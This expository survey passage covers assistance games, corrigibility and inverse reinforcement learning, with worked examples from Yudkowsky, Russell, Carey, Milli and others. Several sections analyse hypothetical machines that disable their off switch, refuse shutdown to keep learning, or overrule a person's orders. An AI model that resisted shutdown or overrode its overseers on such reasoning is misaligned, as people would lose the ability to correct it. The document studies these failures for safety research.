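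Robbie can reach this point on very little evidence. Suppose Harriet errs 10% of the time, and before Robbie asks her anything, it hears her praise a neighbor's kitchen in the same color. If the remark is as reliable as her answers, she is nine times as likely to make it when she would like the plan. The odds that she would like it rise from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1, and the error rate that Robbie tolerates falls from 33% to 5.3%. Her error rate is now above that limit, so Robbie starts painting without asking. If she then protests, the odds fall back to 4 to 1, but painting is still worth 4 on average, so Robbie carries on.

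This is good for Harriet on average if Robbie's confidence is accurate. But if she would like only 80 of every 100 plans that Robbie is 99% sure she'll like, painting without asking is worth 4 on average, while asking her is worth 7.76, given that she errs 2% of the time. Robbie still calculates 9.7 for painting and slightly less for asking, so it doesn't ask.

### Fully updated deference

An uncertain machine defers to a person because she has information about her preferences that it lacks. Once it has learned all it can from her, it has no further reason to defer and optimizes its own estimate of those preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference and has long argued that it undermines the case for uncertain machines.

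Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post to which both Russell and Yudkowsky replied, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical machine that makes office supplies. The machine assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue. If the machine now guesses between the other two, the expected result is half of the achievable value. Letting the programmer switch it off is better if people, pursuing what they really want, would achieve more than half by themselves. With a thousand possibilities left instead of two, a guess would be worth a thousandth of the achievable value, and even quite incompetent people would do better than that.

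But the machine can also refuse to be switched off, keep learning until it knows which product people want, and then make it. This is worth the full amount, so it beats both guessing and shutting down. Yudkowsky adds that the machine can stop investigating before it is certain, once it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts. It then acts on the average of the possibilities that are left. A capable machine can foresee reaching this point and has a reason to protect itself long before then.

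If people wanted red paperclips, the machine would give them red paperclips. In the version that worries Yudkowsky, none of the three possibilities is true, because nobody wants the universe filled with paperclips. The machine asks people for their favorite color, and once they answer red, it has nothing more to ask them.

### When should a robot disobey?

The Berkeley group had already studied how learning affects obedience in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's version of an assistance game, the human sometimes gives bad orders and the robot decides at each step whether to obey. One kind of robot always obeys, while another infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best according to its estimate.

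In a simplified game where each step is independent of the last, a robot that infers the person's preferences as well as possible provably never does worse on average than an obedient one if its model is accurate, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. An obedient robot can do no better than its orders, but a robot that remembers earlier orders can notice when a new one doesn't fit them. As its estimate of the person's preferences approaches the truth, it obeys only the orders that are actually best. In simulations with ten actions, ten features of preference and a Boltzmann-rational human (λ = 0.5), the robot's obedience fell as it learned, while the reward rose above what obedience would have earned. Less rational people gained more from such a robot in the end, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

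Milli and colleagues then gave the robot an incorrect set of features. Robots that were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could leave the person worse off than an obedient robot would. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than a robot with the correct set, and still learned to do as well as possible. Suppose Robbie assumes that Harriet cares only about a lamp's brightness, and wants either as much or as little as possible. She asks for the medium lamp because its light is warmer. No preference that Robbie considers makes the medium lamp the best choice, so Robbie will never have a reason to prefer that lamp, however often she asks. If Robbie's model included warmth, Robbie could learn what she wanted.

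Averaging over the posterior was the best method when the robot's model was correct, but *maximum likelihood* was safer when the model was wrong. A robot using maximum likelihood ignores its prior and adopts the preferences that make the person's orders most probable. It follows the person's first order whenever some preference on its list would make that order the best one. A wrong value of λ also doesn't affect its choice of action, because halving λ and doubling every reward predicts the same choices, and doubling the rewards doesn't change which action is best. A robot that averages over its posterior has neither guarantee.

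This gave Milli and colleagues a way to detect missing features. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and calculates, for each one, whether it would have obeyed had that been the only order it ever received. If its model has the right features, it should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it wouldn't have, the model probably leaves something out, and the robot obeys from then on. In simulations this robot did better than a robot without this check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should lean toward obedience at first and eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders.

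### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, adapted this model to test whether robots with programming errors would still be *corrigible*, a term Soares and colleagues had used for machines that accept correction and shutdown. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to Harriet, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only she knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ.

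| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty robot calculates it | 2 | 54 |

When θ is 1, Harriet orders the safe action. A working robot infers that θ is 1 and obeys. The faulty robot thinks the risky action is better for either value of θ, so it can only explain her order as a random slip. Its model of her assumes that slips happen less than 1% of the time and are equally likely for both values, so it learns nothing from her order. It expects the risky action to be worth 28 and takes it, and she loses 50. This happens in 5% of games. Even if every other game goes perfectly, the average is −1.05, and Harriet would have been better off without a robot.

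A shutdown button helps only if engineers build the robot to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. Suppose Harriet can tell the robot to switch itself off, for a payoff of 0, after it has set out on the risky path but before it does any harm. If the robot decides for itself whether to obey, a faulty one calculates an expected payoff of 2 or 54 from continuing and ignores her. If it always shuts down on command, Harriet can always order the safe action. A working robot obeys, for a payoff of 1, while a faulty one sets out on the risky path and she shuts it down for 0. Her average payoff is 0.9.

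That solution fails if the robot can get to the risky payoff by a route on which the button doesn't work. The faulty robot takes that route because Harriet might otherwise stop it. Carey tried two repairs. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes the faulty robot stop, but also the working one, so the game's value is zero. The second gives the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button reduces the robot's reward even slightly. If avoiding it increases the reward slightly, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else, the robot avoids it and the losses return.

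The earlier theorems do not cover these cases because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct. Carey points out that people want a shutdown button for when the designers' other precautions have failed, and a correct posterior is one of those precautions. A sign error would ruin almost any design, but in an assistance game the robot's willingness to accept correction comes from the same calculation that contains the error. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work despite mistakes in the prior, the reward function or the list of actions. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework.

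He also found a case that the test for missing features would not catch. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's model treats the two as the same action. The robot predicts every choice perfectly, so it passes the test. It then takes over and always performs the bad one. If the good action was to shut down, the robot will ignore that instruction forever.

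### A longer game

A machine with more than one job can also refuse to switch off when its model is correct. In the earlier example, Robbie gained by disabling its switch because Harriet could reject the kitchen painting only by switching Robbie off, and then it would not cook dinner. If she can also answer "not that, but stay on," Robbie no longer has this reason to disable the switch. It paints and cooks when she likes the plan, only cooks when she doesn't, and earns 13, the same as with the switch disabled. If Harriet is rational and still presses the switch, she must think nothing else Robbie might do is worth having.

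The extra answer helps less when Harriet makes mistakes. Over many days, she has to judge long plans whose consequences depend on one another, and she will probably judge them less accurately than a single action. A higher error rate gives Robbie more reason to overrule her. Robbie could ask her about small steps, which she can judge well, but then it has to interrupt her more often. If she would gain 10 units of value from a painted kitchen, and each question reduces that gain by 0.05 units, asking about each of 200 steps uses up the whole gain.

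Small changes to the rules of the game can therefore make an uncertain machine disobey, but the disobedience is often mild. If Robbie stays on after Harriet tells it to switch off, in order to learn what else she would like, it waits or asks about dinner rather than painting the kitchen. Carey's faulty robot carries out the action Harriet tried to stop. Both fail a strict definition of corrigibility, but only Carey's robot causes a loss that she can't undo.

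### What the program replies

Russell's main reply to Yudkowsky, published on Astral Codex Ten, was that the paperclip machine depends on a prior no sensible designer would use, one that gives zero probability to everything except a universe full of office supplies in a few colors. Russell's machine would start from a weak prior and converge gradually, and until then it would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more.

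In Bayesian inference, evidence can raise any probability except zero. If the true hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a million and each observation is ten times as likely under it as under the alternatives, six observations bring it to about 50% and seven to 91%. Carey's robot could not recover because its program excluded the correct reward function. If it had given the correct sign even a small probability, Harriet's repeated orders for the safe action would soon have raised it.

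This works only if the truth predicts the person's behavior better than the alternatives do. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some alternatives predict it equally well, like the four explanations of Harriet's cake. If the designers gave the perverse cake hater too much weight, watching Harriet would not correct the error. A prior that includes every reward function and every planner never excludes the truth, but the designers still have to decide how much weight to give each link between preferences and behavior. Carey adds that a real machine would need shortcuts in its reasoning, which could leave something out again.

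Russell also argued that the final function need not be perfect. If the prior excludes the truth but includes a function whose optimum gives people 99.9% of the achievable value, he wrote, that is "probably way better than their own unaided efforts." This is right, but the 99.9% describes the outcome of optimizing the function, not how closely the function matches people's preferences. A function can agree with a person's preferences about nearly everything and still have a terrible optimum, because the machine may sacrifice the one thing that the function leaves out. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model of human preferences lacked a few features could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Yudkowsky believed that every rule anyone knows how to state would, after seeing all the evidence, settle on an average so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy them.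 He did not prove this in the exchange, and Russell did not offer a rule that avoids the problem.

A second reply is to let the machine add hypotheses when its existing ones fit badly. In *Human Compatible*, Russell wants machines to be able to add features of people's preferences that they had not known about. Robbie could give a small probability to "something I haven't thought of" and start obeying, or look for new hypotheses, when that probability grows. Suppose Carey's faulty robot gives this possibility 0.1% and treats Harriet's two possible orders as equally likely under it. The robot's own model gives an order for the safe action a probability of at most 0.5%, so each such order multiplies the odds of the unknown possibility by at least 100. Its probability rises to at least about 9% after one order and 91% after two.

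This seems to be the best answer to Carey's sign error, though it works more slowly if the model allows for many slips. If the robot assumed that Harriet chose at random 40% of the time, it would need about ten orders instead of two. The method can't help with the 2018 problem, because the machine looks further only when its model fits badly, and the cake lover, the dieter and the creature of habit all fit Harriet's evenings perfectly. Carey's robot that confuses two actions also predicts perfectly, so it would have no evidence that its model is wrong.

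The third reply is to accept Yudkowsky's conclusion. If a machine has correctly learned what people want, they lose nothing when it stops deferring, because the machine would switch itself off whenever that was best for them. Yudkowsky agrees that people would not need to correct a machine with a perfect rule for learning preferences. But he considers this a solution to a different problem, because a machine with a slightly wrong rule would resist correction just as firmly.

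Russell, like Shah, was not worried about a machine that stayed on only to keep observing, as long as this was guaranteed to be harmless. If there were any doubt, for example because the machine was blocking a railway line, it would have a reason to ask. This argument covers the period of learning but not what the machine does afterward. People also cannot rely on the machine's confidence as a sign that it has learned correctly, since a wrong model of Harriet's planner can make it just as sure as a correct one would.

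According to the blog post, the disagreement came down to whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of what people want that could not be corrected. Russell also argued that finding a good learning rule is easier than writing down human values. He compared the first task to writing a square-root algorithm and proving it correct, and the second to guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning preferences would be much simpler than the preferences themselves. But a programmer can check a square root by squaring it, and by the 2018 theorem, behavior provides no such check on an inferred reward function.

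### Corrigible in one round

A machine can also ignore a person because it misreads the purpose of her actions, even when her true goal is among the goals it considers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows this with a block-building game. Harriet, the person, and Robbie, the machine, have stacked two blocks and will add one each. Harriet wants either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

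Suppose Robbie thinks there is a 20% chance that Harriet wants A, and assumes that she builds as if she were alone. She must place her block at the side to build A, but could equally well place it at the side or on top to build B. A block at the side therefore only doubles the odds of A, raising its probability from 20% to 33%. Robbie still thinks B is more likely and puts its block on top, which completes B. If Harriet puts her block on top, Robbie becomes sure of B and completes it with a block at the side. She can't get A whatever she does. The same happens whenever Robbie's initial probability for A is below one third, even if Robbie assumes that she is more rational.

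Lazarski and Fisac solve this with the kind of iterated reasoning that Russell used for paperclips and staples. If Harriet knows that Robbie reasons this way and sometimes picks the worse reply, she would compare the expected payoffs of her two moves. With λ = 1 for Robbie's replies, those payoffs are as follows.

| Harriet's move | If she wants A | If she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Block at the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
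| Block on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She places her block at the side if she wants A and on top if she wants B. If Robbie expects her to reason this way, a single block at the side makes it certain that she wants A, whatever nonzero probability it gave A at the start. Her move is informative only because the Robbie she imagines makes occasional mistakes. If its replies were perfect, both moves would be worth the same to her.

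Their theorem covers games in which every goal has its own identifying actions and the person loses nothing by taking them. In these games, one round of this reasoning produces a pair of policies that is optimal for the whole game. Robbie can compute them about as easily as if it had been given the goal, whereas solving assistance games in general is intractable.

The theorem assumes that the true goal is on a list known to both players, that Robbie gives it a nonzero probability, and that Harriet is perfectly rational. If Robbie models her as Boltzmann-rational, then in this example a block at the side raises the probability of A to only 31% when her λ is 1, and to 71% when it is 5. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method by calculation on the same two shapes, without human participants. The game has no off switch, so "corrigible" here means Harriet can steer Robbie to any goal on the list.

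Harriet also has to know how Robbie interprets her moves. Suppose she builds as if she were alone, and wants A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. The ordinary Robbie always builds B and earns an average of 1.6. The Robbie that treats her moves as signals earns only 1.2, because it builds A every time she wants B and happens to start at the side. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this kind of worry, and reply that a robot that responds more strongly to people's actions gives them more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This is true for a Harriet who wants A, since the ordinary Robbie would never build it for her.

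The method offers no protection when the goal is missing from the list. If Harriet wants a plain tower of four blocks, she puts her block on top. After one move, Robbie becomes certain that she wants B and puts the last block at the side.

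## What further evidence could pin a person's preferences down?

Robbie can safely act without asking only if what it has learned about Harriet is right. Researchers have proved several theorems about *identifiability*, that is, whether any amount of the available evidence would single out one reward function. Some concern people in specially designed environments, and others concern choices with uncertain outcomes. Each theorem assumes something about the planner, whereas the 2018 impossibility result applies to a machine that assumes nothing about it.

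### Experiments on a rational person

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions could explain a perfectly rational person's behavior. A reward function fits if, in every state, the action she takes leads to at least as much discounted reward as any alternative. Usually many reward functions fit. One that gives every state the same reward always does, because then no action is better than another. So if a rational Harriet eats cake every evening, her behavior is consistent with her caring about nothing.

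*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity arises because the same preferences can be written in many ways, such as by doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each. *Experimental* ambiguity comes from watching a person in too few environments. In the paper's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through it when that adds no steps. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, it must value y too.

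An experimenter who could freely redesign the environment could remove all the experimental ambiguity. If there are 1,000 states, the experimenter divides them into 500 pairs and lets the person choose, within each pair, whether to stay in one state or move to the other. Repeating this with the chosen states leaves only the best one after about ten rounds, and another ten rounds find the worst. In each of the other states, the experimenter then lets the person choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst, and adjusts the odds until she is indifferent. Russell used this method of gambles to put numbers on lives. Seven rounds of it place every state within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the whole procedure takes about 27 experiments.

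The method assumes that the person chooses perfectly. If Harriet always took the worse option, her answers would be just as consistent, and the experimenter would record her preferences in reverse order. Amin and Singh also have to set aside the constant reward function, which no experiment can rule out. They allow their method to give any answer if the person has no preferences, and remark that researchers are usually interested in agents they believe to have some. That belief is sensible, but it is still a small normative assumption.

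Real experimenters have less control. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, Amin and Singh gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest nothing. The best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. They report that repeated experiments, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, were effective.

### The same preferences in different circumstances

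Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, considered an agent that chooses noisily, following the Boltzmann rule in the case of a single choice. Noise makes inference easier because how often the agent chooses an option shows how strongly it prefers that option, whereas a perfectly rational agent's choices show only which option it prefers.

Even with this planner fully known, one environment is not enough. Cao and colleagues prove that anyone can pick an arbitrary value *V*(*s*) for each state, standing for how well the agent expects to do from there, and find exactly one reward function that fits both those values and the observed policy π:

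*R*(*s*, *a*) = (1/λ) log π(*a* | *s*) + *V*(*s*) − γ E[*V*(*s*′)]

Here *s*′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. With 100 states and 5 actions, a reward function has 500 numbers. The policy fixes 400 of them and leaves 100 free. The policy alone does not determine whether an action is attractive because of its immediate reward or because of the states it leads to.

Their second theorem shows that an observer who sees two agents with the same reward function can recover that function, up to a constant that affects no choice, if the agents discount the future at different rates or their actions have sufficiently different effects.

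The cake example shows how. Suppose Harriet is the weak-willed dieter, who gains 2 from the taste and loses 3 in health the next day. She gives each day half the weight of the day before, and she is Boltzmann-rational with λ = 1. Skipping the cake is worth 0. Now suppose someone could delay the effect on her health.

| Health effect comes after | Weight she gives it | How good the cake seems to her | She eats it |
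|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% of the time |
| 2 days | 0.25 | 1.25 | 78% of the time |
| 3 days | 0.125 | 1.625 | 84% of the time |

Robbie sees only the delays and the percentages, but it can convert each percentage back into the value in the third column. The value rises by 0.75 and then by 0.375, so she must halve the weight she gives the health loss with each day of delay. Robbie can then calculate from the size of the rises that the health loss is 3, which leaves 2 for the taste. A cake lover who gained 0.5 from the taste and lost nothing later would eat the cake 62% of the time at every delay. Robbie has also inferred the discount factor, which the theorem by Cao and colleagues assumes the observer already knows.

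So more evidence can distinguish a cake lover from a dieter, but this doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because Robbie assumed that Harriet leans toward whatever seems better to her. The dieter's negative, who leans toward whatever seems worse, would produce the same percentages at every delay.

The experiment measures how much Harriet discounts the future, but it can't establish whether the discount is a mistake, and Robbie needs to know that to decide what to do. If the discounting is a flaw in her planner, a slice of cake is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to her and Robbie should keep cake out of the house. If she cares less about later days, a slice is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and Robbie should bring her one.

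The theorem can also fail in practice when the two circumstances are too alike. If the only weights Robbie could compare were 0.50 and 0.51, Harriet would eat the cake 62.2% of the time in one case and 61.5% in the other. If Robbie missed this difference, it would conclude that she had no health concern. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of the answer depends on how strongly the two situations differ. Their theorem does provide a partial check on the assumed planner. If no reward function fits the behavior in both situations, then either the planner is wrong or the two agents don't share a reward function.

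### What uncertain choices add

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Cassidy Laidlaw and Russell found that a person's preferences can be easier to identify when she is unsure how her choices will turn out.

Suppose Harriet decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. If she always knew whether it would rain, and took the umbrella only on wet days, Robbie would learn only that getting soaked is worse for her than carrying the umbrella. Now suppose she has a forecast and takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is 30% but not when it is 20%. If she weighs the risks correctly, getting soaked is between 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 and 1/0.2 = 5 times as bad for her as carrying the umbrella.

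This inference depends on what she believes. If she distrusts forecasts and mentally doubles every chance of rain, the true cost is only between 1.7 and 2.5. Laidlaw and Russell also allowed for some people who choose less than optimally, but they still had to restrict how those people could go wrong.

### Which ambiguities and errors are harmless

Robbie may not need to identify the reward function exactly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, groups together all reward functions that would produce the same data, and separately groups those that would give the same answer in the intended use. The data are good enough if every reward function that fits them gives the same answer.

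Some ambiguities are harmless by this standard. Suppose we added 9 to Harriet's reward whenever she entered the kitchen, subtracted 1 for each step she stayed there, and subtracted 10 when she left. With a discount factor of 0.9, going in and leaving on the next step adds 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and the changes also cancel out over longer visits. Changes of this kind, called *potential shaping*, never affect which policies are best, so a robot that learned the altered reward function would plan as well as one that learned the original.

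Other ambiguities are harmless only while circumstances stay the same. Suppose a medicine helps half the time and harms half the time, and Harriet's choices show that taking it is worth 3 to her on average. She may value the two outcomes at +10 and −4, or at +3 each. Robbie can't tell which from her choices at these odds, and he doesn't need to know unless the odds change. If a new version of the medicine harms 90% of patients, it is worth −2.6 to her in the first case and still +3 in the second. An advanced machine would put people in many situations they had never been in, so this kind of ambiguity matters for ambitious value learning even if it is harmless in a narrow task.

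In this framework, each data source has a fixed planner, such as perfect or Boltzmann-rational choice, so the data depend only on the reward function. If the planner could be anything, every reward function would fit Harriet's policy, and all of them would fall into one group. The data would then be good enough only for uses where her preferences made no difference.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) relaxes this by letting the machine assume one planner while the person has another. It treats two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and proves that this happens only when they differ by potential shaping, by multiplication with a positive number, or by shifting reward between possible outcomes without changing the average, as with the medicine. It then shows that a mistake about the planner is harmless exactly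 when the real person always behaves as the assumed person would with an equivalent reward function.

A wrong value of λ is harmless because it only rescales the rewards, as Milli and colleagues had found. A mistake about discounting is more serious. Suppose Robbie knows that Harriet gains 2 from the taste of cake and sees her eat it 62% of the time, but thinks she gives the next day 90% of its full weight instead of 50%. It infers that the harm to her health is only 1.5/0.9 = 1.67, so it values a slice at 0.33 to her when the true value is −1. If she tends to choose whatever seems worse and Robbie assumes the opposite, it gets the whole ranking backward.

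Skalse and Abate think nobody could realistically build a model of human behavior free of such errors, except possibly in narrow domains, as Christiano did. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines whether the inferred reward function at least stays close to the true one when the model is somewhat wrong. It considers small changes in the observed policy, as in the example of the nearly identical delays, and wrong values for the planner's parameters, as in the example of the wrong discount.

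### Reading many kinds of behavior as choices

Researchers have also widened the range of behavior that a machine can learn from. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, even if she never consciously considered the others. A designer specifies the set of options, *C*, and a *grounding* function, ψ, that translates each option into robot behavior. The translation is necessary because a reward function can score a robot's path across a room but not a sentence or a push. If *r* is the reward function, the probability that the person picks option *c* is

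P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(λ · *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(λ · *r*(ψ(*c*′))),

where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. If an option could lead to several behaviors, its score is their average reward. With two options, this is the familiar Boltzmann rule.

| What Harriet does | Her options | What Robbie compares |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | The two routes | One route with the other |
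| Demonstrates a task | Every way she could have done it | Her way with all the others |
| Pushes Robbie's arm aside | Every push she could have given | The paths that would result from each push |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Every instruction she could have given | The paths that fit each instruction |
| Switches Robbie off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there with finishing the plan |

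The formula also covers evidence from the state of a room, such as Russell's vases on tables.

Suppose Robbie is bringing Harriet coffee, which is worth 2 to her, and is about to cross a white rug. Robbie thinks it equally likely that she doesn't mind and that the crossing itself is worth −4 to her. She switches Robbie off, which is worth 0. With λ = 1, she would do this 88% of the time if she minded and 12% of the time if she didn't, so the probability that she minds rises from 50% to 88%. Later, Robbie shows her the route across the rug and a detour that delays the coffee, reducing its worth to 1. She picks the detour, which she would do 95% of the time if she minded and 27% of the time if she didn't. Combining the evidence from both choices raises the probability to 96%, assuming the choices are independent given her reward function.

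What Robbie should infer from being switched off depends on the options it thinks Harriet had. Suppose she could have pointed it to the detour instead. If she minded the rug, she would usually have done that, so switching Robbie off raises the probability that she minds it only to 74%. Jeon and colleagues call the choice among kinds of feedback a *meta-choice* and recommend learning from it, but warn that a designer who can't observe the set of options can get it wrong. Their experiments suggest that a robot should ask for demonstrations early, when it knows little, and for comparisons later, to refine its estimate.

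Combining sources of evidence makes much better use of what people do and gives Harriet's off switch a lasting effect on Robbie's beliefs. Combining them doesn't weaken the 2018 theorem, because all these actions are part of her policy. In the formula, reversing the sign of λ and of every reward leaves every probability unchanged. Jeon and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that λ is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what is better for them. They add that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

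### Armstrong's explicit assumptions

Armstrong accepted that a machine needs assumptions about the planner and tried to find good ones. Version 0.9 of his research agenda, from 2019, starts from the comparisons people make in their mental models. If Harriet pictures herself out of breath on the stairs and finds this worse than an evening without cake, the machine should count that judgment as a partial preference. It should then combine many such judgments into one utility function, taking account of her preferences about her own preferences. Armstrong states that moving from her judging something worse to its being worse for her is a normative assumption. Like Russell's two movies, the agenda gives priority to what a person thinks about an imagined future over what she does.

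A machine would still have to tell partial preferences apart from everything else in a person's mind. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) described an optimistic and a pessimistic answer. In the optimistic version, people label a few examples, such as the effect of social security numbers on what people would pay, which is a case of anchoring bias. The machine generalizes from these to categories of preferences, beliefs and biases that match ours. It can then use the literature in which people discuss their preferences, including psychology papers and novels. Without the labeled examples, this writing would be just more behavior to interpret, because a machine could explain every book as the act of a perfectly rational author who had some reason to write those words.

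In the pessimistic version, the categories don't separate so neatly. Armstrong argues that the anchoring bias is formally very similar to a taste, while racial bias and hindsight bias are quite different from the anchoring bias and from each other. The brain also reuses its parts, as when moral feelings about purity draw on disgust. The machine would then learn categories that fit the labeled examples but fail on new ones. People could correct it, but it would go wrong again wherever they hadn't provided labels. More intelligence would not help, just as it would not help a machine learning to classify pictures from wrongly labeled examples.

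People interpret each other easily, so the machine might copy whatever in the human brain does this. Armstrong thinks the same difficulty could arise again, because this ability may be entangled with the rest of the brain, and the machine might already need to understand people to find it. When Steven Byrnes, another researcher, suggested that even a perfect model of the brain would not be enough without a way to read preferences from it, Armstrong promised a further post on the question.

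A reader named Sammy Martin proposed a way to get by with fewer assumptions. People often approve of things that they don't do, and Martin suggested that a machine should compare what they do with what they approve of. Harriet's preferences would be the same whether she was eating cake or judging someone's plan to eat it, so any difference between her actions and her approval must come from her biases. This seems useful, but it doesn't show whether her actions or her approval are biased. If Harriet eats cake but approves of skipping it, she may be weak-willed at the table or vain when she answers questions. Martin agreed that people would still have to label some biases and said that how many labels the comparison would make unnecessary was an empirical question.

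The labels are another weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann had already cited evidence that the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. They considered replacing human labels with a theory in which people make the best use of limited thinking time, or behave in ways that were rational in their ancestors' environments. This would give a machine a principled prior over planners. But they thought it would be extremely difficult to do, and said it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

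The most basic objection is that normative assumptions may be unnecessary. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong answers a commenter called Veedrac, who accepted that simplicity can't distinguish a planner and reward function from their negatives on paper. But Veedrac thought it might distinguish a physical person who skillfully pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes and reliably fails. Armstrong replied that a person's preferences are an interpretation that others choose to make, not a fact about the person. He argued that the interpretation feels like a fact because evolution gave people similar equipment for empathy, so they interpret each other in similar ways. A machine without that equipment could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they were fully rational, and, he wrote, "it would not be wrong."

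An objector in the discussion compared preferences to temperature. We can choose a scale that gives hotter things higher or lower numbers, but some things are still hotter than others. Likewise, the objector argued, a person really does like some things more than others, whatever function we use to represent this. This is a good reply to the claim that preferences are only an interpretation, but it helps a machine less than it seems to, because the machine would still need a way to identify which brain states amount to liking something. People learned which thermometer readings meant hotter by touching things and comparing what they felt with the readings. A machine has no such access to what Harriet feels, so someone has to tell it which of her reports and reactions to trust. Armstrong said it was enough for him that people have preferences in a subjective sense, and that the challenge was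 to give the machine the human way of recognizing them.

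## Have experiments recovered preferences from people who make systematic mistakes?

Armstrong wanted people to label some human biases so that a machine could learn to recognize the rest. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to do without labels by having a machine learn a person's planner and reward function together. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine that assumes she is noisily rational can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A machine that assumes she cares too much about the present might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

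### Learning the planner and the reward together

Shah and colleagues accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so they looked for the weakest assumptions that would make learning possible. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, which lets a machine combine evidence from many tasks. But a person who pursues the opposite goals and always fails would also plan the same way every time, so they added the assumption either that the machine knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

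Their planner was a neural network that takes a maze and a reward function and returns a policy. If the rewards in some mazes were known, the researchers trained the network on those mazes, froze it, and adjusted the rewards in the other mazes until the network reproduced the person's behavior. If no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner in simulated mazes, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior. This second stage could move the network away from near-optimal planning.

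The experiment used 12 programs in place of people. They moved around random 14 × 14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One program planned perfectly. Two discounted the future so steeply that small rewards nearby could divert them, and one of these planned for this by taking a detour. Another looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged the risk of slipping off course. The other six were noisy versions of these. The machine learned from 8,000 demonstrations. Its score was the share of the achievable reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the reward function the machine had inferred.

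| How the machine treated the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational choice | 79.7% |
| Learned it, knowing the rewards for 7,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it, with neither advantage | 2.6% |

Learning the planner beat the Boltzmann assumption by about 10 percentage points when the machine knew some rewards and by about 7 when it didn't. The gain varied a lot between demonstrators. Learning with known rewards raised the score from 74.5% to 98.8% for the noisy demonstrator who planned around temptation, but lowered it from 84.1% to 79.2% for the noisy, overconfident one.

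The last row of the table illustrates the 2018 theorem. When the demonstrator was perfect, the machine with neither advantage predicted 72.4% of the demonstrator's moves in mazes with rearranged walls, but scored only 2.6%. The machine that started from a perfect planner predicted only 63.6% of the moves, but scored 88.5%. Shah told Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that pursuing an arbitrary reward function in these mazes would be expected to score near zero, since rewards and penalties roughly balance.

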